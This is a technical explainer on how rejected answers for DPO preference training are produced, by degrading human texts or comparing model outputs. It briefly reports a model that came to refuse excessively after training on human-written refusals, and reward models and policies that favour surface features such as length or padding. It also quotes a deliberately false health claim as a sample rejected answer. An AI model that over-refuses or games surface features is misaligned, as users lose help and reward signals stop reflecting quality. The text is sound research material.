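# Where the rejected answers in preference training come from: degrading human-written text or comparing model outputs

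## What a rejected answer does in preference training

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. It usually comes after developers have trained the model to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate good answers to requests, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two answers, one marked better (the chosen answer) and one marked worse (the rejected answer). Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen one and less likely to write answers like the rejected one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which in this case are answers.

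Training a model to imitate good answers requires only the chosen answer. Preference training adds a rejected answer for contrast, which is useful when a prompt has many good answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for using pairs in open-ended writing, where a reference text is seldom the single best answer. Pairs are also easier to collect, since most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

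Much of the research on rejected answers uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers of open models still rely on it. For example, *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using DPO on more than 200,000 pairs.

### From a comparison to a loss

DPO starts from a formula for a single comparison. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the first beats the second depends only on the difference between those rewards:

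$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

The most direct use of the formula is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). Developers fit the reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the policy to earn high scores while staying close to where it began:

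$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over answers the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers and measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. Without the penalty, the policy could move toward text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

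Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can pursue this objective without training a reward model at all. For any given reward, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \| \pi^*] + \beta \log Z(x)$ for each prompt. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

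Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for a language model. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a probability, written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model, that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. Put the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm, average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, and the result is the DPO loss:

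$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $h_\theta(x,y)$ is an answer's log-ratio, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The log-ratio shows how much training has raised or lowered the answer's log-probability. The margin is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The scaled margin is $\beta$ times the margin, and the loss falls as it grows.

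The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of an answer, which plays the part of its reward. With $\mathbb{E}$ now standing for the average over the pairs,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

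Training moves against the gradient, so each step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large while the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

Suppose that midway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$ (the default in the original DPO experiments and still a common setting), the chosen answer in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has one of −3. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about a twentieth of its own. The margin is 5 and the scaled margin is 0.5, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the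 loss was 0.693 and the weight was 0.5, so the weight has fallen by roughly a quarter.

If an annotator had swapped the labels on this pair, the scaled margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. The mislabelled pair would affect training more than the correctly labelled one, because the formula doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a correct preference that the policy hasn't yet learned. With the correct labels, log-ratios of −4 for the chosen answer and −9 for the rejected one would also give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.474, but the chosen answer would be less probable than at the start of training, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

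### What the loss leaves out

The loss uses only the two texts and their ranking, not the reason for the ranking or how the texts were produced. A rejected answer with one clumsy sentence therefore starts with the same weight, 0.5, as one full of invented facts. The margin is computed from the two models' probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much better anyone judged the preferred answer to be.

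What training extracts from a dataset is therefore whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put this in a formula. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers in the data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

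With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of about a thousand over one that is equally common in both. The factor is the same whether the answer was chosen more often for its reasoning or for its punctuation. The theorem describes a perfect minimum that real training runs do not reach. It also assumes that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, which is false when someone makes the rejected answer by editing the chosen one. It still seems to be a sound guide to which answers training favors.

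Researchers disagree about how much the rejected answer matters in practice. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. One of their measures was the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a model judge compares answers with those of a baseline. On one large prompt set, when the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, lowering the rejected answer from high quality to the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. They conclude that the chosen answer matters most. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, that rejected answers have an outsized influence on the loss, and that this is why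 DPO often fails to raise the probability of the chosen ones. Both findings can hold, because a rejected answer may strongly affect the policy even if its exact quality makes little difference to the final score. Pan and colleagues varied only the quality of the answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether it matters in what way a rejected answer is bad.

Direct preference optimization is also less closely tied to the original objective than its derivation suggests. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it is exactly equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback only if both answers come from the reference model, human labellers behave as Bradley-Terry assumes, and the policy is flexible enough to take any form. Even the original summarisation experiments did not meet the first condition, because the preference data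 came from a different, though similarly trained, model.

### Two sources of rejected answers

One way to get a rejected answer is to degrade a good one. The developer keeps a skilled person's text as the chosen answer and has an editor model rewrite it to break a written principle, such as the rule that a story should keep a consistent point of view. *Weaver* (2024), which describes a family of models for creative writing, reports 25,000 such pairs. The developer can label each pair without comparing the texts, because the rewrite is meant to be worse.

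The other way is model comparison. One or more models write answers to the same prompt, and a person, a reward model, or a judge (a language model asked which answer is better) picks the winner. Sometimes the stronger model's answer is simply assumed to be better. The losing answer becomes the rejected one. Its faults are unplanned, and no one has to identify them.

An answer is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. Model comparison can supply either kind, and some developers use both in turn. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes DPO on a fixed set of 245,898 pairs, followed by an online stage that uses only the prompts from an existing dataset, not its answers. Degradation normally gives two off-policy answers, one from a human writer and one from the editor model.

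That can cause problems with chosen answers too. The developers of Index SLM first used human-written refusals of unsafe requests as chosen answers and their own model's responses as rejected ones. The model assigned the human refusals very low probability, and *Index SLM Technical Report* attributes its excessive refusing and loss of earlier abilities to being trained towards them. Refusals that the model wrote itself did not have these effects. The report's account is brief and covers only refusals, so the finding may not apply to stories or essays. *Weaver* is also partly protected from the problem because its chosen texts come from its supervised fine-tuning data, and that training should already have made them more probable.

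### Noise, bias, closeness and coverage

The loss does not depend on where a pair came from, so one source of rejected answers can work better than another only by producing better pairs. Four properties of those pairs matter.

Noise is the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is at least as good as the chosen one. When the rejected answer is better, the pair trains the model to prefer the worse answer, as the swapped example showed.

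Bias concerns everything else that differs between the two answers. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) separates the differences a developer wants the model to learn, such as greater helpfulness, from irrelevant ones, such as writing style in a factual answer. An irrelevant difference should largely cancel out if it points one way in half the pairs and the other way in the rest. If it always favours the chosen answer, the policy can learn that surface feature as a shortcut instead of learning quality, even when every label is correct.

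Closeness is how similar the two answers are. Huang and Goyal measure it by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and by the gap between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives them. The two measures can disagree, because very different texts may be equally probable. A minimal pair is a pair of close answers that differ in one intended respect and little else. Closeness leaves less room for bias, but an editor model might still introduce it by making the same telltale change every time.

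Coverage is the range of mistakes and answers in the preference pairs, compared with the range that the policy produces or could produce. When a rejected answer contains a mistake that the policy never makes, training on it lowers a probability that is already low. Training directly discourages a mistake that the policy makes often only if some rejected answer contains it.

Some of the evidence on these properties comes from reward models rather than policies. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trained reward models for fiction on about 100,000 pairs. About 30,000 of these paired a human-written story with a constrained rewrite of it, and roughly half the total came from model-written stories that a judge had compared. Each reward model then scored four stories at a time. The best model gave the highest score to the story marked as chosen 75.0% of the time, compared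 with 25% for guessing. Results on noise and shortcuts should transfer fairly well from reward models to DPO, because the loss has the same form. Likelihood displacement has no counterpart in reward models, because they score texts and do not write them.

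## Making a worse version of a human-written text

Degrading a human-written text makes the degraded version the rejected answer by design, so the main task is to make it worse in one respect and otherwise the same. An editor model sometimes fails to make the text worse, and sometimes damages it so badly that the comparison is useless, so the procedure must also check the edits.

Take a constructed example. Someone asks whether zinc lozenges help with a cold, and a pharmacist writes:

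> Zinc lozenges may shorten a cold by about two days, but the evidence is weak because the trials were small and had conflicting results. The lozenges often taste unpleasant and can cause nausea. If you try them, it's best to start within a day of the first symptoms.

The developer wants the policy to learn the written principle "say how strong the evidence is", which the pharmacist's answer follows.

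### Finding a text and a prompt

The pharmacist was answering a question, but most good human writing, such as a novel chapter or blog post, wasn't written in response to one. The usual way to supply the missing prompt is back-generation, also known as backtranslation, in which a model reads the text and writes an instruction that could have led to it.

Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) did this for 20,000 long texts in *Suri*. Because commissioning such texts is expensive, they took fan fiction, books and web pages in equal parts from existing datasets and cut each text to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo then wrote an instruction for each text, with a main goal and about ten constraints on content or style. Three hired readers compared 30 of the texts with their instructions and judged that the texts fully met about 87% of the constraints and partly met the rest.

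Roughly one constraint in eight fits its text imperfectly. This does limited harm when the rejected answer is a degraded copy of the chosen one, because both usually miss the constraint to the same degree and the chosen answer is still better. A fault in both answers also largely cancels in the DPO loss. It does not cancel if the developer also trains the model to imitate the chosen text, so the choice of text still matters.

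Back-generated prompts can also differ from what people type. The instructions in *Suri* average about 411 tokens, while the zinc question is one line long. A policy trained only on such long prompts may learn less about answering short ones.

### Turning a principle into an instruction to break it

A writer can break the zinc principle by leaving out the strength of the evidence or by exaggerating it. Exaggeration also introduces a false claim, so a pair built that way mixes the principle with accuracy. Omission is cleaner. A suitable instruction to the editor model would be:

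> Rewrite the answer so that the reader can no longer tell how strong the evidence is. State the finding plainly and add no false claims. Keep the length, the format and all the other advice.

Some principles are too broad for this method. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) studies which features of an answer raise a reward model's score by editing each feature in or out, so every feature must describe a single behaviour that a small edit could add or remove. The same requirement suits written principles. "Answer the question before giving background" meets it. "Be helpful" is too broad, because an editor could make an answer less helpful in many ways at once.

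### Three rewrites of the same answer

A good degradation of the zinc answer changes only its first sentence:

> In trials, zinc lozenges shortened colds by about two days. They often taste unpleasant and can cause nausea. If you try them, it's best to start within a day of the first symptoms.

Both versions have 43 words, mention the trials and give the same advice on side effects and timing. The worse version leaves out the warning that the two-day figure is uncertain. Training on the pair discourages a mistake that a language model could easily make unprompted.

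The clause about researchers fills the space left by the caveat. Deleting the caveat without replacing it would have made the answer twelve words shorter, and thousands of such deletions would let a model pick out the better answer by its length alone.

With a looser instruction, the editor might produce this:

> Zinc CURES colds!!! Science has proved it 100%, so buy some today and forget about doctors.

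The label on this pair is certainly correct, but the rewrite is also shorter, more emphatic, false and potentially harmful. Training can separate the two answers by their exclamation marks alone, and the policy would hardly ever have written the rewrite, so the pair teaches practically nothing about describing evidence.

An editor can also do too little:

> Zinc lozenges might shorten a cold by about two days, though the trials so far have been small and their results conflict. The lozenges often taste unpleasant and can cause nausea. If you try them, it's best to start within a day of the first symptoms.

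Here the editor has removed the words "the evidence is weak" but kept the reasons it is weak, so any reader can still draw that conclusion. Because the rewrite is about as good as the original, marking it as rejected adds label noise.

### Anchoring the edit to quoted phrases

He and colleagues guard against both kinds of failure by tying each edit to phrases in the text. They start with two answers to a prompt and a feature that may explain why one scores higher. They first have a model decide whether each answer shows the feature and copy out up to five phrases as evidence, each no longer than five words. They discard the feature unless it is clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other. In a second call, a model makes the edit around those phrases and changes other text only where necessary. When the task is to add a feature, they also tell the model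 not to correct mistakes or make general improvements, and allow it to return nothing if a small edit isn't enough.

In the zinc answer, the anchors would be "may shorten", "the evidence is weak" and "were small and disagreed". Including the last phrase in the list makes the editor less likely to leave in the reasons the evidence is weak.

In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is why cattle can fly. The original answer opens by saying that they cannot, and the rewrite is meant to remove one feature of it, which is giving the direct answer before the context. The rewrite starts with the physical adaptations that flight requires and says "cannot fly" only at the end of the second sentence. The facts hardly change, but the reward model's score falls from 7.06 to 5.75.

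To measure the benefit of anchoring, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs of answers and had two model judges score the rewrites from 1 to 10. A high score meant that the rewrite made the intended change and little else. When the edit removed a feature, anchored rewrites averaged 9.3 and 9.2 with the two judges, compared with 8.0 and 8.4 for rewrites made with a plain instruction. When the edit added a feature, the gap was about 0.2 points or less. Anchoring seems to help most when the editor has to take something out, as in the zinc example. However, the comparison somewhat favors anchoring. The anchored version skipped features that did not suit a pair, which may have left it with easier edits, and one of the judges was the same model that wrote the rewrites.

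### Checking and storing the pair

A program can compare the length and format of the two versions and count the changed words, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether the rewrite is worse, and only in the intended way.

Such a check can remove a large share of the pairs. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues wanted to stop reward models from favoring surface features such as padding and polished wording. They left the chosen answers alone and had OpenAI's GPT-4o add one such feature to each rejected answer. A separate GPT-4o call then compared the two answers in random order. They kept a pair only if the chosen answer was better in substance and only the rejected answer showed the feature. They started with 500 pairs for each feature. For one reward model they report six features and 775 remaining pairs, which is about a quarter if all six went through the process. Bad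 edits don't account for all the losses, since some pairs exceeded a length limit and some chosen answers may already have had the feature. A developer can still expect to make more rewrites than the final dataset will hold.

A fall in a reward model's score is a less dependable check. He et al. trained models to name the features behind a high score, then removed those features from the answers. Across three reward models, the score fell in only 46% to 59% of cases. In the other cases, the named feature may not have mattered or the edit may have been too weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

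Once a pair passes, the developer stores the prompt and the two texts, ideally along with the principle, the instruction and the name of the editor model. The developer can then count the pairs for each principle, or drop every pair from an editor model that turns out to leave a recognizable pattern in its edits.

### Choosing the errors in advance

In 2024, Meta used a simple form of degradation for the versions of its Llama 3 models that could read images. According to its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a text-only model inserted subtle but meaningful errors into conversations from the fine-tuning data, such as a changed object or a mistake in a calculation. The original became the chosen answer and the altered copy the rejected one. This keeps the two answers similar, but it leaves much of the choice of error to the text-only model.

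Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, specified the errors in more detail. Models that describe images often mention things the images don't show. The researchers had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, insert such details into 17,000 answers. In captions, it could add objects that often appear with those in the picture, alter the relations between objects, or change attributes such as colour. One picture shows two men in a small boat, one watching a television. The rejected caption adds fishing poles, which would suit a boat, and has both men watching the television. In reasoning tasks, GPT-4V put errors into the steps and changed the final answer only where the errors required it.

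Zhou and colleagues also degraded the image itself. In a second stage of training, they added random noise to the picture and let the policy predict each token of the answer from the noisy version. The policy always received the preceding tokens of the correct answer, so the $i$-th token of the rejected answer was

$$y_{l,i} = \arg\max_t\; \pi_\theta(t \mid x^n, y_{w,<i})$$

where $x^n$ is the prompt with the noisy image and $y_{w,<i}$ is the correct answer up to that point. When noise obscures the picture, the policy relies more on common associations. After "there are a knife and", for example, it may predict "fork" when the picture shows a plate. With too much noise, it predicts "pixel". This method keeps the rejected answer close to the chosen one and fills it with the policy's own mistakes, but it does not guarantee that any particular token is wrong.

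Errors can be listed more exactly for tool calls, which are structured requests in which a model names a program and supplies its parameters. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts with eight errors that can occur with any tool, including a wrong tool name, a missing required parameter and an empty value. The open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote a checklist for each tool, with sample queries, faulty calls and notes on how to correct them. To make a rejected answer, the same model received a checklist, a user's query and the correct call, and changed the call to contain one of the errors. The prompt ruled out invented parameter names, which would presumably have made the error too obvious.

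In one pair, the user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The correct answer calls two tools. The rejected answer is identical except that it also gives the area tool the setting "n: 4", which belongs to the tool for finding large numbers.

Cui and colleagues trained four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on a benchmark called Seal-Tools. The models averaged 79.0 out of 100 on a measure of correct tool names and parameters when the rejected calls were based on the general checklist alone, and 89.2 when they were also based on the checklists for individual tools. The researchers trained with KTO, a method related to DPO that treats each answer separately as good or bad, because DPO failed on pairs this similar.

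Their editor could choose which error to insert, so the mix of errors depended on which ones it tended to choose. A developer who wants a set mix, such as missing parameters in 40% of the pairs, can draw an error type for each text beforehand and give the editor only that one. Some errors won't fit some texts, because the editor cannot remove the account of the evidence from an answer that has none, or a required parameter from a call that has none. The developer therefore has to count the types again after the edits and checks, and make more pairs of the types that fell short.

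### Changing the instruction instead of the answer

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trains judges without human preference labels. It relies on a good answer to one question often being a poor answer to another. The researchers selected 20,582 human-written requests that called for reasoning, and a model wrote the chosen answer to each. The model then wrote a modified request, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good answer to it, which became the rejected answer to the original request. In the zinc example, the modified request might ask whether lozenges prevent colds, and a careful answer to it would not address whether they shorten a cold.

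The method yields rejected answers that are fluent and competent but miss the point of the request. It gives little control over how close they are to the preferred answers, because the model writes each one from scratch. Wang and colleagues also sampled 15 judgements of each pair from the model in training and discarded the pair if none matched the intended label. This probably removes some mislabelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled ones that were too hard for the model.

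Pham and colleagues altered the instruction and left the human text as it was. GPT-4-turbo made a small change to each constraint so that the text no longer satisfied it. There is then no rejected answer at all, only one text $y$ with a correct instruction $x_w$ and a corrupted one $x_l$. They trained on these with a modified form of ORPO, a method that combines imitation with a preference term and needs no reference model:

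$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text, and $\lambda$, set to 0.4, is the weight of the preference term. The loss falls as the text becomes more probable under the correct instruction relative to the corrupted one. Standard DPO would be harder to apply to this data because the term $Z(x)$ does not cancel when the prompts differ.

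Because both sides of the comparison use the same text, the model cannot use length or style to tell them apart. But the preference term never includes a bad text, so the model learns to match a text to its instruction and does not learn to avoid any particular fault. In *Suri*, people generally preferred the resulting model to one that Pham and colleagues had trained by imitation alone, mainly because it worked the constraints into its text more coherently and informatively.

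Altering the instruction instead of the text also reduces how much the editor has to write. The corrupted instructions average 386 tokens, while the texts run to several thousand, so rewriting the texts would have required roughly ten times as much output.

### Asking for a bad answer from scratch

A developer can also ask a model for a bad answer. As with degradation, the label comes from the instruction rather than from a comparison. RLCD, a method from 2023, likewise gets its two answers from contrasting prompts. Unlike a degraded text, however, the bad answer isn't based on an original, so the two answers may differ in facts, examples, structure and length as well as in quality.

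Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, had the model being trained write both answers, prompting it once for an answer worth 10 out of 10 and once for an answer worth a lower score. They did this because small models are poor judges. When they had the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B score answers on a five-point scale, about 80% received a 4, so the scores were of little use for ranking the answers.

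Xu and colleagues trained in three rounds and raised the requested score for the rejected answer each time, so that the two answers grew closer in quality. The requested scores were 3, 5 and 7 according to the results, although the description of the method gives 9 for the last round. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.4 after the first round to 25.9 after the third. When they kept the requested score at 3 throughout, the AlpacaEval 2 score finished at 23.7.

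Ratings from a separate reward model confirmed that requesting higher scores produced better answers on average, but the chosen answer may not be better in every pair. The prompts also led some answers to include phrases saying they were worth 10 points, which the researchers had to filter out before training.

Wang and colleagues compared asking directly for a bad answer with their own method, which uses answers to a modified request. On RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers, the judge scored 75.4 before training, 80.7 after training on the directly requested bad answers, and 83.8 after training on the answers to modified requests. Asking directly for a bad answer therefore helps but is probably not the best option, at least for training judges. Neither method edits an existing answer, so the result does not show how degradation would have compared.

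### Starting texts and costs

Although these methods have much in common, few of them begin with human writing.

| Pipeline | Starting material | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Weaver* | Human-written texts | The answer |
| *StoryAlign*, in part | Human-written stories | The answer |
| Pham and colleagues | Human-written books, fan fiction and web pages | The instruction |
| Llama 3, image models | Fine-tuning conversations from mixed sources | The answer |
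| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly model-written answers about images | The answer or the image |
| Cui and colleagues | Model-generated tool calls | The tool call |
| He and colleagues | Mostly model-written answers from preference datasets | The answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Human-written requests with model-written answers | The request, followed by a new answer |
| Xu and colleagues | Prompts only | Nothing, since the policy writes both answers |

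Much of the detailed evidence on editing therefore comes from texts written by a model. The findings about making small, accurate edits probably apply to human texts too. But when a model edits a person's writing, only the rejected answer contains model-written phrases, and experiments that start from model-written text do not test the effect of that difference.

Human texts are likely to be the largest expense if the developer commissions them. Existing texts are cheaper but have legal restrictions. For copyright reasons, Pham and colleagues released only the titles and identifiers of the books they used. A developer can make several pairs from one text by breaking a different principle in each rejected version, which spreads the cost but makes the dataset less varied than its size suggests. A developer without human texts can instead have a stronger model improve the policy's own answer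 to make the chosen one, as in CLAIR.

Writing the principles takes skilled labour, but the developer can reuse each one across many texts. The number of model calls, however, grows with the number of texts. Suppose a developer rewrites each of 10,000 texts twice, breaking a different principle each time, and each rewrite takes one call to find the phrases to change, one to edit them and one to check the result. This takes 60,000 calls. If a quarter of the rewrites pass the check, the developer gets 5,000 pairs, at twelve calls per pair.

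Human checking costs the most per pair, so researchers tend to do little of it. For *Suri*, one author reviewed 50 corrupted constraints and found the changes small and effective. Even with no failures in a random sample of 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 checks without a failure.

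## Comparing answers written by models

A developer who compares model answers collects prompts, samples answers, labels them and selects a pair, without needing a good text to start from. Recipes differ mainly in whether the answers come from one model or several, and in who or what decides which answer is better.

### Sampling, labelling and selecting

Prompts are easy to collect because they need no answers attached, but getting varied answers takes a little more thought. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token and gives the same answer each time. A developer who wants two different answers must therefore use a temperature above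 zero or a second model. Two answers from one model tend to be alike in style and quality, while answers from different models usually differ more.

The judge either compares two answers directly or scores each one. With scoring, the developer also needs a rule for choosing which pairs to train on, because four scored answers contain six possible pairs and 200 contain 19,900.

### People as deciders

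The oldest datasets rely on people to compare the answers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including 118,263 pairs on helpfulness from Anthropic and 92,858 on summaries from OpenAI. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a preference alone doesn't show the reason for it.

It is easy to guess wrongly why an annotator preferred one answer to another. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) reproduces an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators also explain their choices. The user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer answer, objecting in the notes to the shorter one's tone, which seemed snarky, and to its request that the user rephrase in English. Without the notes, this choice could be mistaken for a preference for detail. DPO doesn't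 use the notes, so training on this pair could reward length as easily as courtesy. A degraded answer, by contrast, comes with a record of what the editor was supposed to make worse.

### Many models and a judge

*UltraFeedback* replaced the human annotators with GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They included several sizes of some model families so that the same family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. They also gave each model a randomly drawn principle, such as one about honesty, to vary the answers.

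GPT-4 then scored the answers, about 256,000 in all, from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, with a description of what each score meant, and had to explain its scores. Each answer's overall score is the average of these four, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the chosen one. Six pairs per prompt would give about 384,000 pairs, but the dataset has 340,025. Ties presumably account for much of the difference.

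To test whether scoring aspects separately helped, Cui, Yuan and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of each answer's aspect scores and another on a single overall rating, adding the same outside preference data to both. Across four datasets, the first model matched human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. But GPT-4 had scored the aspects with the answers side by side and given the overall ratings one answer at a time, so the small gain may come from the side-by-side scoring.

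The models in the pool are long out of date, so later researchers often keep the prompts and generate new answers.

### Many models for the chosen answer, one for the rejected

A newer recipe treats the chosen and rejected answers differently. In *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the preference data for a family of models from TeleAI, China Telecom's AI institute. They reserved a tenth of their fine-tuning prompts for DPO and added new ones, some of which targeted the previous model's failures. A pool of outside models answered each prompt once, with greedy decoding, and the latest TeleChat models answered it several times at high temperature.

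A program checked answers where possible, by running unit tests on code, comparing the results of mathematics problems with the known solutions, and verifying constraints such as a required format. For open-ended prompts, a judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 on usefulness, adherence to instructions, integrity and accuracy.

The chosen answer had to have the highest score for its prompt and score at least 8. If several answers tied for the highest score, one from a TeleChat model took priority. The rejected answer always came from a TeleChat model and had to score at least 2 points lower than the chosen one.

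Suppose the outside models' answers to the zinc question score 9 and 7, and TeleChat's own answers score 9, 8, 6 and 4. The TeleChat answer that scored 9 becomes the chosen answer. The TeleChat answers that scored 6 and 4 can each serve as the rejected answer, but the one that scored 8 is too close to the chosen answer's score, and the one that scored 7 came from another model. If no answer had scored at least 8, the prompt would have produced no pair.

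Wang, Liu and colleagues required the 2-point gap because judges' scores are unstable, and a smaller gap may not reflect a real difference. They took rejected answers only from their own models so that training would correct the mistakes those models actually make. They allowed up to four pairs per prompt, ended up with 98,273 pairs, and repeated the process over three rounds with new samples from the updated models.

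A possible drawback of the rule for rejected answers is that the policy could learn an outside model's style along with its better content, because whenever an outside model writes the chosen answer, the two answers come from different models. Giving TeleChat priority in ties reduces the number of these pairs but doesn't eliminate them.

### One model and a reward model

The policy can also write both answers. In a common recipe, it answers each prompt $n$ times (often five), a reward model scores the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring become the chosen and rejected answers. One would expect more sampling to help, since the best of 200 answers should be better than the best of five.

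Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that choosing the best and worst from a larger set of answers often doesn't improve the trained model. They used prompts from *UltraFeedback* and four models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected score of 23.8 on AlpacaEval 2 before training. Training on the best and worst of five answers to each prompt raised it to 45.2. With 20 answers the score was 46.9, but it fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

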